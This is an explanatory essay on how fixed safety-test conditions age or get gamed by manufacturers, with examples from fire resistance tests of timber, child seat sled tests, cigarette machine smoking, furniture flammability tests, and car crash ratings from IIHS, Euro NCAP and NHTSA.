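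The issue has become more important because architects now use large glued timber sections, called mass timber, in tall buildings. Gernay, Ma and colleagues, in *Testing timber columns for resistance until fire burnout*, published in December 2025, set out what happened to twelve identical columns, 28 centimetres square, that engineers had designed to last 60 minutes:

| Fire | Columns | Result |
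|---|---|---|
| ISO curve until failure | 2 | Failed after 55 and 58 minutes |
| ISO curve for 15 minutes, then slow cooling | 2 | Failed after 98 and 153 minutes |
| ISO curve for 10 minutes, then slow cooling | 2 | Survived |
| Wood fires in a room of 6 by 4 metres | 6 | All failed, after 35 to 71 minutes |

The fire rating accurately predicted how long a column would last in the furnace. But heating a column for only a quarter of its rated time was enough to make it fail once the researchers let it cool, because heat continued to spread inwards and wood loses much of its strength at only 100°C. Four of the six columns in the room fires also failed after the fire had begun to die down, when firefighters might have been inside. The columns carried the largest load that the design rules allow in a fire, so many columns in real buildings would have more strength in reserve.

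Gernay and colleagues then tried thicker columns, up to 40 centimetres square. These outlasted the spreading heat but failed more than ten hours later because patches of the wood kept smouldering. Another 28-centimetre column survived after the researchers sprayed it with water 35 minutes into the fire.

French tests in 2026 were more encouraging. Efectis (2026), a fire laboratory, built a classroom, an office and a dwelling, each about 8 by 7 metres, with areas of bare timber equal to 54, 95 and 67 percent of the wall area. In the first two, the timber stopped burning by itself. In the dwelling it kept burning, which Efectis blames on flaws in the design of a wall. French rules limit bare timber to 25 percent, and Efectis complains that this figure has no justification. The timber industry helped to pay for the programme, but the complaint is reasonable, since the limit could become another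 number that stays in use after people forget where it came from. However, the columns in the earlier tests failed because of heat already inside the wood, so a room can still collapse after the flames go out.

American rules deal with the uncertainty by covering the wood. According to RISE, a Swedish research institute, the 2021 International Building Code allows mass timber buildings of up to 18 storeys if non-combustible material covers all the timber and provides at least two thirds of its two-hour fire-resistance rating.

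### Other fires that engineers may use

Some alternatives keep the furnace and change the curve. Hydrocarbon curves, for places where oil or fuel might burn, rise much faster and reach higher temperatures, and tunnels have their own curves. A slow-heating test covers materials that react to fire, such as paints that swell into an insulating foam. Gales and colleagues note that these paints sometimes fail to swell when the heat rises slowly, so the standard curve can overstate how well they protect. ISO's *Fire-resistance tests* (2025), the new edition of ISO 834, adds further heating curves to match the European standard.

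Other methods replace some or all of the test with calculation. A parametric curve estimates how the temperature in a particular room rises and falls during a fire, based on the room's fuel and openings. The Eurocodes, Europe's shared rules for structural design, contain such curves, but the curves assume the whole room is equally hot. Engineers have started to design for travelling fires, although the Ulster researchers say design codes do not yet cover them. In performance-based design, an engineer chooses several plausible fires and calculates whether the whole structure would survive each one.

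The law often permits alternatives to the standard fire curve. O'Loughlin and Hopkin (2017), in *Fire safety*, point out that in England and Wales it requires only that a building remain stable "for a reasonable period". The tables that specify fire resistance in minutes are guidance, which most designers follow because it is simpler. Sweden already had a realistic replacement for the standard fire in the 1970s. Even when engineers model realistic fires, they sometimes still express the results in minutes on the standard curve. For a proposed particle collider at CERN, the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes a plan to model realistic tunnel fires from ignition to decay, but allows the result to be converted into minutes on the ISO 834 curve "for convenience".

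### A ranking or a prediction?

Defenders of the furnace test argue that critics fault it for not representing every fire, which it was never meant to do. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Fire Tests of Building Construction and Materials* (2026) calls the result "a relative measure" and warns that the exposure does not represent all fires. An architect choosing between two fire doors needs to know which performs better under the same conditions, and a test based on a different fire for each building could not show this.

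This is a good defence of the test but a weaker one of the codes. A code that requires a two-hour rating for a tower assumes that two hours is enough, and a ranking can't establish that. Even the ranking can depend on the fire. Of two beams with equal ratings, the one protected by swelling paint may do worse in a slow fire, and a timber column may keep weakening long after the test burners would have stopped.

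Law and Bisby think the system has nevertheless been good enough for most buildings and most fires. The furnace is severe, so a wall that lasts a long time in it is likely to be useful in a real fire, and fires have rarely caused major structural collapses. But severe fires are also rare, so the rarity of collapses is less reassuring than it seems. Glenn Corbett, a former fire officer, adds in *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don't Get Better with Age*, an opinion piece in Fire Engineering, that the American system for reporting fires doesn't record how fire-rated walls and floors performed. Bisby wrote in *Structural fire safety when responding to the climate emergency* that structural engineers mostly don't know what level of safety the ratings provide.

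A regulator starting today would probably still want one standard fire for comparing products, since testing every wall against every plausible fire would be far too expensive. It would have no reason to choose exactly the 1918 curve, but another curve would be nearly as arbitrary. Keeping the old one is a fairly harmless kind of lock-in, because changing it would make a century of test results harder to use.

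The lack of a cooling phase is harder to defend, at least for timber. Gernay and colleagues added one in a furnace by lowering the temperature about 10°C a minute, so laboratories can do the same without a perfect model of real fires. The 2025 revision of ISO 834 changed the criteria for load-bearing capacity and added heating curves, but the standard test still ends without letting the sample cool under load.

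## What happens when test conditions stay fixed and products change?

The standard fire curve has hardly changed since 1918, although the fuel in an ordinary room has changed from wood and paper to plastic foam. Furniture makers switched to foam for reasons unrelated to the test, but the change still made the test less representative of real fires. A more serious problem arises when manufacturers exploit a fixed test condition by designing to the test, which means changing a product in ways that raise its score without an equal improvement in real use.

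A laboratory can tell the two apart by making the condition more realistic and testing the same products again. If the condition is only out of date, the results may get better or worse, but there is no particular reason to expect the products with the best scores to suffer most. If manufacturers have exploited it, much of their apparent progress disappears. Researchers have made such comparisons for child seats, cigarettes and upholstered furniture.

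### A bench from a 1974 Impala

FMVSS 213, the American safety standard for child seats, relies on a sled test. A technician straps a child seat, with a child-sized dummy in it, to a car bench mounted on a sled. The sled then reproduces a frontal crash in which the car's speed changes by 30 miles per hour. The standard limits the loads on the dummy's head and chest. It also limits how far the head moves forward, because a child's head could hit the inside of the car.

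NHTSA originally based the test bench on the front seat of a 1974 Chevrolet Impala. Carmakers have since changed the shape and padding of their seats and fitted shoulder belts in the back. In 2003 NHTSA updated the bench, introduced better child dummies and extended the standard to seats for children weighing up to 65 pounds. In 2012 Congress gave the agency four years to update the bench again to resemble a typical modern rear seat. NHTSA proposed a new bench in November 2020, completed the rule in December 2023 and gave manufacturers three more years to comply, so the new bench became compulsory 14 years after Congress asked for it.

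Two sets of requirements took effect on December 5, 2026:

| Part of the test | Before | Child seats made from December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bench in the frontal test | Represents older car seats | Represents a modern rear seat |
| Car belt holding a seat that has its own harness | Lap belt | Lap-and-shoulder belt, with the lap-belt test also kept until September 2029 |
| Side impact | No compulsory test | Sled test with a simulated car seat and door |

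NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) reports the agency's tests of existing child seats on the new bench. In one series of 40 tests on 24 models, only one seat failed, because the dummy's head moved too far forward. Three other models failed the same way in NHTSA's other tests. A seat can pass even if its readings change a lot, but the agency's researchers had also compared readings from similar tests on the old bench and an updated one, and found no significant differences.

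Child seat makers evidently did not depend on the peculiarities of the old test bench. The bench had aged, but the wait for a new one probably did little harm. A new bench costs a manufacturer about $9,300, so cost can't explain the wait. NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the new bench would save, but it expected new labels in the same rule to save roughly two to six children a year. The labels instruct parents to wait until a child is heavier before turning the seat forwards or moving to a booster.

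NHTSA has a good reason not to make the test much harsher. If a stricter test made child seats more expensive or harder to use, parents might use them less, and more children could die. NHTSA estimates that child seats already cut the risk of death by 54 percent for children aged one to four in passenger cars. Among children under 15 who died in American passenger vehicles in 2020 and whose restraint use is known, 42 percent were unrestrained.

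The lack of a side-impact test was a bigger fault than the old bench. A car door leaves little room to absorb a blow, and a frontal test can't show whether a child's head would hit it. Congress ordered a side test in the same 2012 law. NHTSA issued one in 2022 as FMVSS 213a, which requires the child seat to manage the crash forces and protect the head and chest from harmful contact. It covers seats for children up to 40 pounds or 43.3 inches tall, but exempts safety harnesses, vests and car beds, according to the CPS Board's *FMVSS 213, FMVSS 213a and FMVSS 213b Overview* (2025).

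The side test was due to become compulsory in June 2025. NHTSA postponed it to give smaller manufacturers more time, according to ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026). The agency had said in 2025 that most large manufacturers already met the new standards.

### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

A cigarette-testing machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A pad called a Cambridge filter traps particles from the smoke, and a laboratory measures the tar and nicotine. In March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, told manufacturers they could publish figures from this method. It adopted the method for its own tests in 1967.

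According to the FTC's history of the method in Federal Register (2008), the agency wanted a standard way to compare brands and knew that no test of the time could reproduce how people smoked. Most health officials believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer, so a reproducible measure of tar seemed useful even if nobody smoked exactly as the machine did.

Manufacturers found that they could lower the reading by making tiny holes in the filter. Each puff then draws in fresh air through the holes and less smoke from the burning tobacco. Roughly,

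$$S = V(1-f)$$

where $S$ is the volume drawn through the tobacco in each puff, $V$ is the total volume of the puff and $f$ is the share that enters through the holes. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. They also take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they need, which researchers call compensation. With invented numbers, for a cigarette whose holes supply half of each puff when open:

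| Who smokes it, and how | Size of puff | Volume drawn through the tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, holes open | 35 ml | 17.5 ml |
| Person who takes bigger puffs, holes open | 70 ml | 35 ml |
| Person who covers the holes | 35 ml | 35 ml |
| Person who does both | 70 ml | 70 ml |

A smoking machine that draws 35 millilitres through the tobacco of a cigarette without ventilation holes would draw less through the tobacco of a similar cigarette with them, because air also enters through the holes. It would therefore measure about half as much tar from the ventilated cigarette, although a smoker could easily inhale the same amount from both.

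Dutch retests of cigarettes can show whether a test has been exploited or has aged. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, measured cigarettes with the filter holes covered, and Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke Measurement* (2022) reports that tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide exceeded the EU's legal limits. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) puts real emissions at two to three times the official readings on average. TabakNee belongs to a foundation that is suing over the test, but RIVM's finding also suggests that the official test understates emissions.

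Manufacturers may at first have thought that ventilation made cigarettes safer, as health officials hoped, but they later had reason to know otherwise. In 2006, U.S. federal judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had falsely marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful and had not fully disclosed what they knew about compensation. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote in 2008 that company research from decades earlier had shown that lower machine readings did not mean smokers took in less smoke. The companies never gave that research to the FTC.

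### Withdrawing a test without a replacement

In 1994 the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts on the machine test, and in 1997 it proposed changes based on their advice. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. That review, published in 2001, found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

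The FTC proposed withdrawing its 1966 guidance in July 2008 and received 36 comments, 27 of them in favour. The four main American cigarette manufacturers objected that consumers would be confused if the FTC abandoned a method it had accepted for over forty years, and argued that the agency should keep it until someone approved a replacement. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would choose its own way of measuring.

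A common test method helps people compare products only if the comparison means something. The FTC withdrew the guidance in November 2008, although it said that scientists had not agreed on a replacement test and had no date for doing so. It decided that a misleading official number was worse than no official number. It had been advising consumers to distrust the cigarette tar figures, while advertisements implied that it endorsed them. Because there was no agreed better test, this was not a clear case of lock-in.

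After the withdrawal, companies could still publish tar figures if the figures were truthful, not misleading and properly supported, but they could no longer imply that the FTC approved of the method.

### The machine in European law

The European Union limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Its 2014 tobacco directive requires laboratories to measure these emissions by ISO methods, which use the same 35-millilitre puff and leave the filter holes open. A manufacturer can therefore meet the limits partly by adding holes to the filter.

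In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Netherlands' product safety authority to take cigarettes off the market if they exceeded EU emission limits in real use. They wanted the authority to test with the Canadian Intense method, in which a machine takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and tape covers the filter's ventilation holes. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

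The court upheld the directive in February 2022, in case C-160/20. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarises its reasons:

- The directive requires the ISO methods and mentions no others.
- The tobacco industry's part in writing the ISO standards does not by itself make the directive invalid.
- The studies that the Rotterdam court cited could not undermine the directive's validity, because they appeared after the EU had adopted it.
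- The ISO standards bind manufacturers, who can obtain them, but not the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal.

The ruling on later studies makes it hard to challenge a test in court once it is written into law. Scientists often discover a test's flaws only after that point, and the ruling leaves it to legislators to address them.

The ruling on publication gave the campaigners another chance, because if the ISO standards did not bind the foundation, the Rotterdam court could ask what cigarettes emit when people smoke them as intended. In November 2022 the court found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes broke the limits and gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the law properly, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022). That judgment led to an appeal and a second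 reference to the Court of Justice.

The second ruling, in April 2026, largely removed this possibility. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union says that people must have free access to standards that a law like this one relies on. But the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards, so it could not insist on a different method. The case has gone back to a Dutch tribunal for a final decision.

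Neither ruling found that the ISO machine measures what smokers inhale. Changing the method is now mainly up to the EU's legislators. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) said it intended to propose new tobacco rules that year, but on December 7 Clearing the Air's *EU tobacco revision faces pressure from opposing camps* (2026) still described the revision as planned. Eight governments want stricter rules, and six want more analysis of the risks of newer products. Clearing the Air lists nicotine limits, flavour bans and plain packaging among the eight governments' proposals, but not a new method for machine-smoking cigarettes.

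The argument that the test became locked in is stronger for Europe than it was for America, because the EU uses the reading to decide which cigarettes companies may sell. Taping over the ventilation holes in the filter during testing is simple and would stop manufacturers from using ventilation to meet the limits. But the Canadian Intense method, which does this, represents only one style of smoking, and manufacturers could look for new ways to lower its readings. A lower reading also wouldn't necessarily mean a less harmful cigarette.

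### Foam that passes and furniture that burns

California's furniture test, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), took effect in 1975. A laboratory held a small flame under a vertical strip of bare foam for 12 seconds, then measured how long the foam kept burning and how much of it charred. TB 117 also contained smouldering tests, but the flame test was the main reason manufacturers added flame retardants to the foam. Because California is a large market, many companies used the same foam nationwide. Heather Stapleton of Duke University and her colleagues reported in 2012 that 85 percent of the 102 American couches they sampled contained flame retardants.

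The TB 117 flame test uses a bare strip of foam. When a candle or match falls on a sofa, it usually lights the cover first, and the burning fabric then exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. In a study published in 2012, CPSC staff burned full-sized chairs and found that foam treated to meet TB 117 gave no practically significant improvement in open-flame safety over untreated foam.

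Flame retardants can work in larger amounts. In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards compared treated and untreated versions of several products, including a chair, and found that the treated ones gave people about 15 times as long to escape. But those products were treated much more effectively than ordinary TB 117 foam. Furniture makers had little reason to pay for that protection when a smaller dose was enough to pass the test.

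The chemicals also caused a problem that the flame test did not measure. Until the end of 2004, manufacturers commonly used pentaBDE, which does not bond to the foam and gradually escapes into household dust. In 2008 Ami Zota and her colleagues reported that dust in California homes contained four to ten times as much of this group of chemicals as earlier studies had found elsewhere in North America. They also estimated that Californians had nearly twice as much in their blood as other Americans. In 2010 Julie Herbstman and her colleagues found that New York children with higher exposure before birth scored lower on tests of mental development. This observational study can't rule out every other cause, but it was a serious warning about a treatment with so little benefit.

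Many manufacturers then switched to another retardant, chlorinated tris, which they used largely to pass California's test. In 2011, the state added chlorinated tris to its official list of cancer-causing chemicals.

The rule required foam that resisted a small flame, and furniture makers supplied it without cheating. Manufacturers can design to a test without deceiving anyone if the test is easier to pass than the real hazard is to withstand. The cigarette companies later hid evidence that their low readings were misleading, but an honest manufacturer's product can mislead a regulator just as badly.

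### From a flame to a cigarette

In June 2012 Governor Jerry Brown told California's furniture regulator to revise the test. The new version, TB 117-2013, became compulsory in January 2015. Under it, a laboratory builds a small model of a seat from the fabric and filling, puts a lit cigarette in the crease and covers the cigarette with a piece of cloth. The materials fail if they burst into flames, char too far or are still smouldering after 45 minutes.

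The new test includes the cover and addresses smouldering cigarettes, which have caused many of the deadliest furniture fires. Manufacturers can usually pass without flame retardants by choosing a cover fabric that resists smouldering or putting a barrier beneath the cover. The test does not ban the chemicals, but a separate California law has prohibited most of them in new furniture since 2020.

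Chemtura, which made flame retardants, sued to stop the change and argued that the regulator could not abandon the open-flame test. A state judge rejected the challenge in 2014. The company had a financial interest, but its argument raised a real safety question, because the new test doesn't show how furniture would react to a candle or a lighter. A better open-flame test on complete furniture might have provided protection against such fires. The old test on bare foam provided little, so California lost little protection by dropping it.

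Congress adopted TB 117-2013 as a national standard in December 2020, effective June 2021, which fixed another test condition in federal law. Laboratories use a standard cigarette that NIST developed to burn as strongly as the brand used in earlier tests. Every American state now requires cigarettes that are more likely to go out when nobody is puffing on them, so the test cigarette is harsher than most of those on sale. The mismatch is a safe one, because furniture that resists the stronger cigarette should also resist a weaker one. However, the test gives little indication of how furniture would respond to a phone battery catching fire between the cushions.

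## Can crash ratings keep ahead of cars designed to pass them?

Testers can make it harder for manufacturers to design to a test by changing it regularly. This is easier with a consumer rating than with a legal requirement, because a car that does badly can still be sold, but with fewer stars. The rating organisation relies on publicity to make manufacturers respond.

NHTSA once chose a rating over a rule partly because a rating was faster. In 1994 the agency dropped a planned minimum standard for rollover resistance and proposed to give buyers information instead. NHTSA (2000) then decided to publish that information through its rating programme, which it could start doing almost immediately. Ratings are also ahead of the rule on automatic emergency braking. The agency's ratings for 2027 models cover the technology, but Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking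 Tech in New Cars*, reports that NHTSA has proposed delaying the mandatory rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

### A quarter of the car's front

IIHS, which American insurers fund, has run a moderate overlap test since 1995. In the test, a car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier that crumples on impact, with 40 percent of the car's front striking it. By 2013 every car that IIHS rated was getting the top grade, "good". A test that every car passes may still stop manufacturers from making less safe cars, but it no longer gives them a reason to improve or helps buyers choose.

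In 2009, IIHS researchers found that small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed front-seat occupants of cars with good ratings (cited in Cicchino, 2012, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*). In these crashes, only the outer edge of the car's front hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The structures that normally crumple to absorb the energy are mostly further in, so they absorb less of it.

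IIHS introduced a small overlap test in 2012. The car again travels at 40 miles per hour, but it hits a rigid barrier 5 feet tall with only 25 percent of its front, on the driver's side. Claims Journal (2012) gives the results for the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models:

| Rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
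| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Audi A4, Lexus ES |

Volvo had been running a similar test for its own purposes since the late 1980s, which probably explains why the S60's structure held up best.

IIHS then surveyed Volvo dealers to see whether buyers had noticed. Among the 158 dealers who gave figures for the weeks before and after the announcement, S60 sales rose from 267 to 376, or 41 percent. But the week before the announcement was slow. At the 156 dealerships with figures for four weeks, S60 sales were only 16 percent higher after the announcement than two weeks before it, and total Volvo sales were 10 percent lower. The S60 gained relative to other Volvos, and half the dealers reported more interest in it, but the survey is weak evidence that the announcement raised S60 sales by 41 percent.

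No law required manufacturers to respond, but by 2016 IIHS had counted 13 carmakers that had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

### The side that nobody tested

Because IIHS crashed only the driver's side, a manufacturer could earn the top grade by strengthening only that side. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for that side too. The worst, the Toyota RAV4, would have been rated poor, because its cabin caved in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

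The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, whose structures visibly differed between the two sides, had the worst results. Several of the others looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well, so inspectors could not have found the problem by looking under the bodywork. As in the Dutch retests of cigarettes with their filter holes covered, changing one condition removed much of the apparent progress.

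The manufacturers had a better excuse than the cigarette companies, though. Every car on the road has a driver, but the front passenger seat is often empty, so it made sense to protect the driver first. IIHS had even encouraged carmakers to do this in the short term if it let them improve more models quickly. The cars did protect their drivers, and the rating misled only people who assumed it applied to the whole front of the car.

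IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, five years after the first small overlap results. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, far more than in the first driver's-side round. Manufacturers had known since 2016 that the test might be coming. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side result to win the institute's highest award.

The back seat had fallen behind in a similar way. By 2008 all new American cars had front belts that tighten and then loosen slightly in a crash, but many back seats had neither feature. In 2022 IIHS revised its moderate overlap test by adding a dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child behind the driver. Of the first 15 small SUVs tested, two were rated good and nine poor. A good result in one seat is evidently a poor guide to results in another. The Tucson was rated poor, although it had done best on the passenger's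 side six years earlier, when it was an older design.

### Euro NCAP's timetable

IIHS adds a test when its researchers find a gap. Euro NCAP announces changes to its tests years in advance. A roadmap published in November 2022 set revisions for 2026, 2029 and 2032, and Euro NCAP (2025) confirms that it will now update its protocols every three years. The 2026 revision is the largest since Euro NCAP introduced an overall star rating in 2009.

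Cars now receive up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. The weakest stage determines the number of stars, although manufacturers can shift a few points between neighbouring stages. This limits how far good electronics can make up for a mediocre structure. A car also can't get five stars if the dummy's head, neck, chest or abdomen scores zero.

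Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, explain the crash tests. Euro NCAP had been crashing cars into a rigid wall at 50 km/h, but the law now requires a test of that kind. It therefore replaced the crash with a gentler one at 35 km/h, because many injuries happen at fairly low speeds, particularly to older people, whose risk of injury is about twice that of younger ones. The frontal tests now cover these combinations:

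| Test | Speed | Driver | Front passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset crash with a moving barrier | 50 km/h | Average man | Small woman |
| Full-width crash | 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man |
| Sled | 50 km/h | Average man | Large man |
| Sled | 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman |

Three simulated crashes fill in further combinations of body size and speed. None of the dummies represents an average woman.

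The combinations are demanding because the same belt has to suit very different people. The energy of a moving body is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 102 kg man travelling at 56 km/h has about 5.5 times as much energy as a 47 kg woman travelling at 35 km/h. A belt stiff enough to stop the man before he hits the dashboard may press on the woman's chest much harder than necessary. A softer belt would suit the woman but let the man move too far forward. When a rating uses one dummy at one speed, a manufacturer can choose the best stiffness for that crash. If the rating includes both of these crashes, the manufacturer has to fit a belt that adapts to the person or accept a lower score.

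Euro NCAP has tightened its pass marks as well as its crash tests. Until 2015, a car scored zero for chest protection if the chest of the average-male Hybrid III dummy compressed by 50 millimetres, which represents a 50 percent risk of serious injury. Euro NCAP then lowered the limit to 42 millimetres, or a 25 percent risk. For the small female dummy, it now uses 34 millimetres in the two slower tests. That limit is based on the bones of a 65-year-old, who would still have a 50 percent risk of serious injury at that compression.

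### Crashes on a computer

A simulated crash doesn't destroy a car, so a tester can ask for many more simulated crashes than physical ones. But the manufacturer runs the simulations on its own model of the car and has an interest in flattering results. For frontal crashes, Euro NCAP compares some of the simulations with sled tests and counts the rest only if the model matches those tests well enough.

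For side impacts that throw the driver towards the far side of the car, the check is less predictable. The manufacturer submits its simulations first, and then Euro NCAP picks at random which of them to repeat as physical tests. If the manufacturer submits $N$ simulations, $k$ of them are wrong and Euro NCAP repeats $n$, the chance of catching at least one wrong result is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

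Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 simulations and Euro NCAP repeats two at random. If ten are wrong, Euro NCAP has a 76 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance of catching it is 10 percent. Random checks should therefore deter a manufacturer from using a generally optimistic model, but they could easily miss one doctored result.

Simulation also doesn't correct a dummy's flaws, since a computer model of a Hybrid III has the same stiff neck as the real one. Euro NCAP wants to move to human body models, which simulate bones and soft tissue. In 2026 manufacturers must submit results from such a model to receive full points for the simulated crashes, but the values they submit don't affect the score. Euro NCAP plans to score them from 2029, after three years of collecting data.

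Manufacturers have already found a weakness in the side-impact dummy, WorldSID. If its arm presses on the top rib, a small change in the arm's position can increase the rib's movement from about 20 to 40 millimetres, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from zero to 50 percent. They have designed cars, including their side airbags, to lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib. This makes the reading more consistent, but it may not make a person any safer, because a person's ribs are narrower at that height.

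An international group discussed the problem in 2024 but did not agree on its cause. It plans no change to the dummy, partly because altering one component could disrupt the others. Euro NCAP instead lets manufacturers ask for a more lenient assessment of the top rib if they show that only the arm caused the high reading and that tests with a human body model indicate no extra risk. This should free engineers to design for people rather than for the dummy, but it also makes the manufacturer's own simulations part of the evidence.

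Regular revision has let Euro NCAP correct its mistakes fairly quickly. When it introduced the far-side test in 2020, it expected the WorldSID dummy to measure chest injuries reliably. But the ribs turned out to be too sensitive to the direction of the blow when the dummy leaned over. From 2026 the score therefore depends on how far the head moves, and the other readings serve only as limits.

### American stars

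The American government's rating programme, which published its first frontal crash results in 1979, is older than Euro NCAP and has changed much less. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) calculates that fewer than 30 percent of that year's models would have earned four or five stars for the driver. It took almost 30 years for nearly every car to reach that level. NHTSA adds that cars took only years to approach it in the newer side and rollover ratings. The agency therefore had reason to expect that later tests would stop distinguishing between cars sooner.

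NHTSA made its ratings stricter from model year 2011 and added a crash into a pole. According to NHTSA (2025), it has since added rear cameras and automatic braking to the program but no new crash tests, and most cars now get four or five stars overall.

Pedestrian protection shows how slowly NHTSA's programme moves. Euro NCAP has assessed it since 1997. NHTSA included pedestrian tests in its upgrade plan of December 2015 and adopted them in November 2024, using most of Euro NCAP's methods and injury limits. The tests were due to start with 2026 models, but in September 2025 the agency postponed them by a year, along with new ratings for driver-assistance technology. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that carmakers had asked for the delay because NHTSA had not published the pedestrian test procedures. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*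 adds that the agency wanted time to finish checking the tests on 2025 models and to rewrite its website.

The first results appeared in September 2026, nearly 11 years after the plan. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met the criteria. Buyers see only whether a model passed, failed, has a result pending, or had no result submitted by its manufacturer. A manufacturer whose model already passes therefore cannot improve its rating by protecting pedestrians better.

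Euro NCAP and the American programme are also far apart on driver monitoring. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has reserved its highest driver-monitoring scores for cars that continuously track the driver's eyes and head. According to PolicyRisk, the American programme would start assessing drowsiness monitors with model year 2036 under the roadmap NHTSA proposed in August 2026.

### Two tests that NHTSA wants to drop

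The same proposal would remove two old tests from the American ratings. According to *USA*, a bulletin from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, NHTSA's reason is that it believes both have achieved their original safety goals.

One is the fishhook, which measures how easily a vehicle tips over. NHTSA first rated rollover resistance with a calculation, the static stability factor:

$$SSF=\frac{T}{2H}$$

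where $T$ is the distance between the left and right wheels and $H$ is the height of the centre of gravity. A car with wheels 1.5 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.54 metres up scores 1.39, and an SUV with figures of 1.6 and 0.7 metres scores 1.14. The lower score means that the SUV tips more easily. The calculation takes no account of tyres, suspension or electronics, and in 2000 Congress told NHTSA to add a driving test, as NHTSA's *Fishhook Maneuver Test Procedure* (2013) explains. A machine steers the vehicle sharply one way at up to 50 miles per hour, then reverses the steering at the moment when the body leans furthest.

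In 2007 NHTSA issued a rule that made electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, compulsory. Now that every new car has it, the fishhook test presumably distinguishes between vehicles less well than it used to. From model year 2027, NHTSA would rely on the driving manoeuvre in the stability-control rule and keep publishing ratings based on the static stability factor. Since every new car must already pass that manoeuvre, the published rating would depend on the static stability factor alone, as it did when NHTSA started in 2000.

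The other test checks whether a side airbag could injure someone leaning against it when it inflates. A manufacturer may have to submit results for up to 30 positions per vehicle. PolicyRisk's summary gives two further reasons for dropping this test: nobody has shown that its results correlate with real injuries, and laboratories find them hard to reproduce. If both are true, it is odd that the test lasted so long.

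A lack of correlation between test results and injuries could also mean that the test worked. If manufacturers designed every side airbag to pass, the dangerous ones would never have reached the road, and there would be few injuries to predict. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how airbags designed without the test behave, and such airbags may no longer exist. The agency is probably right that the effort would do more good elsewhere, but a later generation of airbags could bring the hazard back.

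### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

Accident records are fairly encouraging. Cicchino reports that in head-on collisions, a driver's odds of dying are 74 percent lower in a car rated good in the original moderate overlap test than in one rated poor. Across all frontal crashes, drivers of good-rated cars are 46 percent less likely to die. A 2011 IIHS study of its side test found a 70 percent lower risk of death for drivers in good-rated cars hit on the driver's side. US government scores also correlated with death rates among belted drivers in collisions between 1979 and 1991.

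Part of the difference may exist because cars with good ratings tend to be newer and have better belts, airbags and brakes, and because careful drivers may seek them out. Statistical adjustments can reduce the influence of these factors but not remove it. Still, a car's structure could plausibly cause differences this large, particularly in the kind of crash the test imitates.

These studies compare the best cars with the worst, so they don't show how much a further improvement would help once every car rates well. A correlation found in older cars can also weaken as manufacturers design for the test. For example, after some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side, a good driver's-side rating became a less reliable guide to passengers' safety.

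### The price of frequent change

Star ratings from different years don't mean the same thing. Menon (2026) warns in *That Top-Tier Safety Rating On Your 10-Year-Old Car* that American tests have become stricter over the past decade, so a used car that once earned a top rating may not meet today's standard. In Europe, the four assessment stages introduced in 2026 replaced four scores that were defined differently, and buyers can't convert the old scores into the new ones.

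Changing the tests also makes ratings harder for researchers to compare. To find out whether a rating predicts deaths, they need enough cars rated under the same test to have had serious crashes. Even with five years of recent models, Noh and colleagues could not tell whether the gap in deaths between women and men had closed. If Euro NCAP changes its protocols every three years, it will often replace a test before anyone can measure how well it predicted deaths. It will then have to rely more on laboratory research and on injury data from earlier versions of the test.

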